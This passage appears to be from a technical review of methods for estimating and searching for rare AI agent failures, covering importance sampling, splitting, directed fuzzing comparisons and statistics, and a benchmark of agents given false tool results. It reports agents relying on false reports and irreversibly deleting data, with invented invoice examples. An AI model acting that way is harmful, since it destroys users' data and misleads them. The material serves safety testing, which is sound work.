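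Liu and colleagues also tested whether two larger models would answer harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, they give results for three requests, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8% and 1,024 samples per estimate. The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference values than two methods that sample from an altered distribution. Its estimates varied less than half as much as direct sampling would for the rarest outcome, but about as much or slightly more for the other two. Five repetitions are too few to measure this spread well, but the result fits the general pattern that these methods help most when the outcome is too rare for direct sampling to be practical.

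The samples remain usable if the definition of the outcome changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, their best estimates for the broader outcome were within about 2% of the reference. Estimates from methods that had altered the distribution to suit the old definition were off by about 60%. A tester could therefore reuse old runs after deciding to count deletions that only the provider can reverse, if the saved record shows which deletions those were.

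### From single responses to agents

These experiments with splitting, altered models and weighted ensembles all concern single responses rather than agents, although Yang and colleagues give agents as their motivation. *SCARCE* (2026) covers multi-turn conversations, using levels learned from a model's hidden states to estimate the chance of a policy violation per turn. Applying any of these methods to irreversible deletions or abandoned tasks is a reasonable design, but it has not yet been tested.

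Copying is the most obvious difficulty. An unfinished response is just text, but each copy of an unfinished agent run needs its own full snapshot of the environment. The copies also need fresh randomness, because if the simulated user and the tools replay fixed replies and the model almost always picks its most likely word, 900 copies may all end the same way.

The tester's estimate should include the tools' own randomness. If a server times out in 2% of calls in real use, it should time out in 2% of calls in the simulation, including those made after a restart. Williams and colleagues found that errors in recreating the environment caused most of their largest mistakes. In the worst case, they predicted 1.7 instances of a misbehaviour per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of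 about 2.5.

Long runs are a particular problem for altered models. Tools respond to a given call the same way whichever model made it, so their probabilities cancel out of the correction. But the correction still multiplies one ratio for each token the agent writes. If the altered model makes each token 0.1% more likely, a 50-token text has a weight of about 0.95, and a 20,000-token run has a weight of about two billionths. Small differences between runs can then produce enormous differences in weight. Splitting and weighted ensembles avoid this because they sample only from the original model.

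Long runs also make every method expensive. At the SWE-bench prices used earlier, the 3,700 runs in the ideal example would cost about $2,600 to $13,200, or somewhat less, since restarts skip the first steps. Direct sampling with the same error would cost roughly $200,000 to $1 million. With 100 runs per level instead of 1,000, splitting would cost about a tenth as much, and its error would be 60% in the ideal case, still small enough to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 100.

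The tester can save more agent runs by measuring some steps without the agent. Suppose that the archive of invoices is incomplete in 0.2% of monthly runs, that the verification tool hides the gap in 2% of those cases, and that the agent then deletes an original 30% of the time. The loss rate is 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 12 per million runs. The tester needs the agent only to measure the last factor, and 100 restarts from states in which the first two conditions hold would estimate it to within about 15%.

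The tester can estimate the other two factors from logs, but 10,000 logged runs would contain about 20 incomplete archives and probably no hidden gap. To measure the second factor, the tester could run the verification tool by itself on many incomplete archives, which takes little compute. These tests have to recreate whatever made the archives incomplete. If the overloaded server that skipped a file also truncates the list of mismatches every time, the second factor is 100% instead of 2%, and the loss rate is 600 per million.

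## Checking that the direction helped

The directed search for lost invoices should produce about nine hits in 320 runs. Those hits alone do not show that the milestones helped, because an undirected search with the same faults and budget might have found as many. The tester can calculate how many hits the undirected search would find in an invented example, but has to run the search to find out in a real one.

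### Switching off only the direction

A directed tool should be compared with the same tool without its scores. For the invoices, the undirected version starts from the same snapshot and uses the same 60 faults, agent, oracle and budget, but picks its pairs at random. If anything else differs, nobody can tell what caused the result. *Attention Distance* (2025) follows this rule for programs. It puts a new distance, computed with a language model, into AFLGo and changes nothing else, including seed selection, although the same distance often did better inside other fuzzers.

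Another control is to shuffle the scores among the faults, so that the tool is just as selective but the scores no longer carry information about the faults. In the invoice example, a search that kept eight faults at random and repeated their pairs would reach the outcome only about 7% of the time, compared with 28% for random pairs. Concentrating on a few faults therefore makes the search less likely to reach the outcome unless the scores are good enough to compensate.

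The budget must include preparation. In the invoice search, that means the 180 runs that test single faults. In other searches, it may include calls to a judge, restarts and the runs used to train a predictor. The tester also has to repeat the whole search, not just individual runs within it. Nine hits in one search count as one success because they may all depend on the same lucky choice of eight faults.

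### Searches that never hit

The usual measure for directed fuzzers is time to exposure, the time from the start of a search to its first confirmed hit. For agents, the number of runs is often more useful than hours. Suppose the tester carries out five invoice searches with each version and stops each one at its first hit or after 320 runs:

| Version | Runs until the first hit |
|---|---|
| Directed | 184, 190, 197, 215, no hit |
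| Random pairs | 95, 270, no hit, no hit, no hit |

The median number of runs to a hit is safer to compare than the average. It is 197 for the directed version and above 320 for the random one. Averaging only the searches that found a hit gives 196.5 and 182.5, but the random version looks faster only because this leaves out its three failures. Counting each failure as 320 runs gives averages of 221 and 265, which is the right order but understates the gap, since the failed searches would have taken an unknown number of further runs.

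The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the probability that a search with one version beats a search with the other, with ties counting as half. Pairing each directed search above with each random search gives 25 pairs. Each of the four successful directed searches beats every random search except the one that took 95 runs, for 16 wins. The failed directed search loses to two random searches and ties with three, which adds 1.5. The effect size is 17.5/25 = 0.70, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

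The Mann-Whitney test ranks all ten results together and gives the probability of a gap at least this large if direction made no difference. For these results it is 0.33, so the advantage could easily be luck. With 20 searches per version and the same proportions, the effect size would still be 0.70, but the probability would fall to about 0.03.

Such comparisons are expensive for agents. The ten searches above used 2,431 runs, which would cost about $1,700 to $8,700 at the SWE-bench prices. Forty searches would cost four times as much. A tester could first compare the versions on a smaller task with a shorter fault list and one known dangerous pair. This is a reasonable, cheap way to find a broken score, but it can't show how much direction will save on the full list.

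### How the setup changes the winner

The group that built DAFL examined these problems in detail. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, reviewed 14 papers and then ran AFLGo, Beacon, WindRanger, SelectFuzz and DAFL on 12 known bugs. They repeated each combination 160 times with a limit of 24 hours, which took 30 years of processor time in total. Three choices that papers often leave unstated were enough to change which fuzzer looked better, and a fourth turned a narrow lead into a very large one:

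| Choice | Bug | Result with one option | Result with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two faulty lines is the target | 2016-4492 | Beacon 333 s, DAFL 787 s | Beacon 499 s, DAFL 149 s |
| Whether to count crashes only at the reported line or at every line the bug can affect | 2016-9831 | WindRanger 487 s, DAFL 1,218 s | WindRanger 155 s, DAFL 93 s |
| Whether the patch used to confirm a crash is incomplete or complete | 2016-4491 | AFLGo 16 successes, DAFL 63 | AFLGo 158 successes, DAFL 71 |
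| Whether to leave out or include analysis time | 2016-4489 | AFLGo 226 s, Beacon 248 s | AFLGo 429 s, Beacon 4,881 s |

The times are medians. The middle two rows concern the oracle, and an agent search can go wrong in the same way. If the oracle detects a deletion only when the agent uses the delete command, the oracle will favour whichever version produces that command, even if the other destroys more data by overwriting it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the exact target and the full procedure for confirming a hit, along with the analysis time.

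They also found that most comparisons had too few repetitions. The 14 papers averaged 16 repetitions, and half used 10 or fewer. When Kim and colleagues divided their 160 runs on one bug into groups of 10 or 20, the ranking of AFLGo, Beacon and SelectFuzz changed from group to group. They recommend more than 20 repetitions.

Finally, they object to using the Mann-Whitney test when some runs time out. On one bug, DAFL had a median time of 703 seconds and AFLGo 1,066, but DAFL timed out in 17 of 160 runs and AFLGo in one. With timeouts counted as 24 hours, the Mann-Whitney test favoured DAFL (p = 0.014), while the log-rank test found no significant difference (p > 0.5). The log-rank test comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long events take to happen. Each time a run succeeds, it compares the two fuzzers' shares of the runs still going, so failed runs don't have to be given a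 made-up time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the Mann-Whitney test is unsuitable when there are timeouts. That seems too strict when every search has the same limit, because each failed search is then slower than every successful one, and the failed searches can tie for last place, as in the invoice example. The two tests disagree here mainly because DAFL is usually faster but more often fails completely. A single number doesn't show this, so Kim and colleagues also recommend a cactus plot, which shows all the times in order from shortest to longest. The tester should decide before the comparison whether reaching the target quickly or reliably matters more.

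Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 papers and found that many of them disregarded existing guidelines. *Attention Distance* repeats its experiments 50 times, but when a fuzzer fails in more than half of the runs, the paper reports the time of the successful runs only.

### Comparing with a strong undirected search

The undirected version used for comparison also has to be good. When Geretto and colleagues added AFLGo's method to the modern fuzzer LibAFL, it rarely helped. They also rebuilt Hawkeye and DAFL on LibAFL and tested the original Beacon. None of the directed fuzzers beat plain LibAFL overall.

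The reason was often the time spent preparing the program before the search. LibAFL found one bug in the database SQLite in about three minutes, while the Hawkeye version needed more than two hours, nearly all of it to build the program. Beacon took 35 to 40 hours to prepare OpenSSL for the three bugs it could handle there, longer than the 24 hours allowed for the search.

But some large gains don't show up in the averages. The DAFL version found one Poppler bug in all 16 runs, with a median time of 14 minutes including the build. LibAFL found it in only half of its runs, with a median of 20 hours. A tester should report each target separately, because direction can help a lot on one target even when it is useless on most.

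Geretto and colleagues measure such differences with a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which each version's remaining unsuccessful runs hit the target. A ratio of 2 means that one version's rate is twice the other's. Their method cannot estimate this ratio when one version always succeeds and the other never does, although direction would have helped most in that case. The Vargha-Delaney effect size can still be computed there and equals 1.

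### Do closer runs lead to more hits?

A smaller test checks only the distance measure. The tester picks ten fault setups that the measure scores as close to the outcome and ten that it scores as far from it, then runs 20 random variations of each, for 400 runs in total. All the setups should belong to the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result. If the close setups lead to 12 hits and the far ones to four, the measure is probably useful, provided the 12 hits are spread over most of the close setups. If nine of the 12 come from a single setup, the result is better evidence about that setup than about the measure.

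This test matters because a sensible distance can still fail it. Wen and colleagues concluded that the distances they compared for programs may not reflect how hard it is to trigger the target.

### Does a hit repeat?

A search selects lucky runs, so its hits may not repeat. Suppose it tries 1,000 fault setups once each, and each setup leads to a deletion in 1% of runs. The search will report about ten hits. If the tester repeats those setups ten times each, about nine of them will show no further deletion (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

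The tester should therefore calculate a setup's hit rate only from fresh repetitions, excluding the run that first drew attention to it. The tester also needs a similar number of fault-free runs to see whether the fault makes the deletion more likely. When comparing a directed and an undirected search, the tester should repeat each hit from either search the same number of times and count only those that meet the same standard.

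### Does the oracle agree with people?

In SSCBench, the test of false tool results by He and colleagues, three people independently read 120 runs with injected faults and marked whether and when the agent relied on the false information. They did not know which model had produced each run or what the automatic label was, and a fourth person settled every disagreement. The researchers then checked several automatic judges against these labels.

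One language-model judge, which was given a description of each fault, did fairly well overall, with an F1 score of 0.82. But it wrongly reported that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where a fault was present and the agent had not relied on it, compared with 5 of 32 runs without a fault. Testing the judge on ordinary runs would have made it look much more reliable than it is on the runs a fault search produces.

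Errors also depended on what evidence the agent saw. Another judge recognised 93% of cases of reliance when the agent had seen contradicting evidence early, but only 9% when that evidence never appeared. This could distort a comparison between searches, because the judge would count few of the hits from a search that finds well-hidden faults. People checking an oracle should therefore review reported hits, faulted runs reported as misses, and some runs in which nothing contradicted the fault.

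### Could the agent have noticed?

Even when a hit is repeatable and everyone accepts it, the agent may have ignored evidence of the fault, failed to look for it, or had no way to find it. SSCBench separates these possibilities. It has 120 test cases in simulated shops and airlines, 30 for each of four faults: a return flight dated too early, a wrong payment type, a wrong option on an ordered item, and a flight change that fails but reports success. He and colleagues tested five agents in 1,191 faulted runs.

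For every run, they recorded when the false information arrived, when the agent had seen enough to contradict it, and when it first used the affected information. Every case had a possible route to the evidence before that first use, but the agent might not take it. The results for the falsely reported flight change, using one run per case and agent, were very different across agents:

| Agent | Saw the evidence before first use | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
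|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of these 141 runs. They did so in all 84 runs in which they had not seen the evidence in time, and in 17 of the 57 in which they had. Only those 17 could be cases of ignoring the evidence. The lower rate among agents that had seen the evidence does not prove that seeing it reduced reliance, since a more careful agent may both check earlier and reason better. But a paired test supports the idea. When He and colleagues made the stored reservation agree with the false report, reliance rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

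Agents can rely on false information even when the evidence against it is in plain view. In all 149 runs, they relied on the impossible return date, although the same reply included the outbound flight that contradicted it.

In 26 of the 27 runs in which agents saw the evidence only after using the false report, they no longer endorsed the report at the end. Recognising the mistake late is useful if it was a message to a customer, but it does not restore a deleted file. The tester should record separately whether the agent avoided the mistake, whether it later recognised it, and whether it repaired the damage.

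These results point to a risk for directed searches. If agents fail more often when the evidence is hidden, a search that only counts hits will increasingly find faults that nobody could notice. The invoice search even has a milestone for hiding the gap. A comparison should report how many hits had evidence the agent saw, how many had evidence it could have found, and how many had none. If direction increases only the last group, the search has found weaknesses in the tools, but the tester has learned little about the agent.

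### When the search goes wrong

If the distance keeps falling but no hits come, recording the last steps separately helps show where the search is stuck. The Magma benchmark distinguishes between reaching a faulty line, triggering the bug and detecting it. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three undirected fuzzers reached 77 of the benchmark's 127 bugs in 24-hour tests but triggered only 43. For an agent, the corresponding events could be a delete request, the permanent loss of the data, and a report from the oracle.

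A short remaining distance can also be very hard to cover. Ralli and Coppa describe a seed one step from its target where the fuzzer must guess a 32-byte secret, and another three steps away where it need only change one bit. AFLGo gives more energy to the first. Ralli and Coppa also warn that when a search has several targets, the easiest can take most of the energy and leave the others almost untested, which is one reason every hit may involve the same fault.

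| Symptom | Likely causes | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance falls but hits do not come | The score rewards something other than progress, the last step is blocked, or the oracle misses hits | Vary close and far setups equally often. Carry out the last step with a script and see whether the environment allows it and the oracle reports it |
| Every hit is the same fault | One easy fault takes most of the runs, or the milestones describe only one route | Remove that fault and search again. Then limit each fault's share of the runs |
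| Hits vanish on repetition | The first hit was lucky, the snapshot is incomplete, or the oracle raised a false alarm | Repeat with and without the fault from the original snapshot. Have people read the first run without seeing the oracle's verdict |
| Direction loses to random search | The scores carry no information, the filter dropped useful faults, or preparation costs more than it saves | Shuffle the scores. Run pairs that include discarded faults. Compare the results with and without preparation costs |
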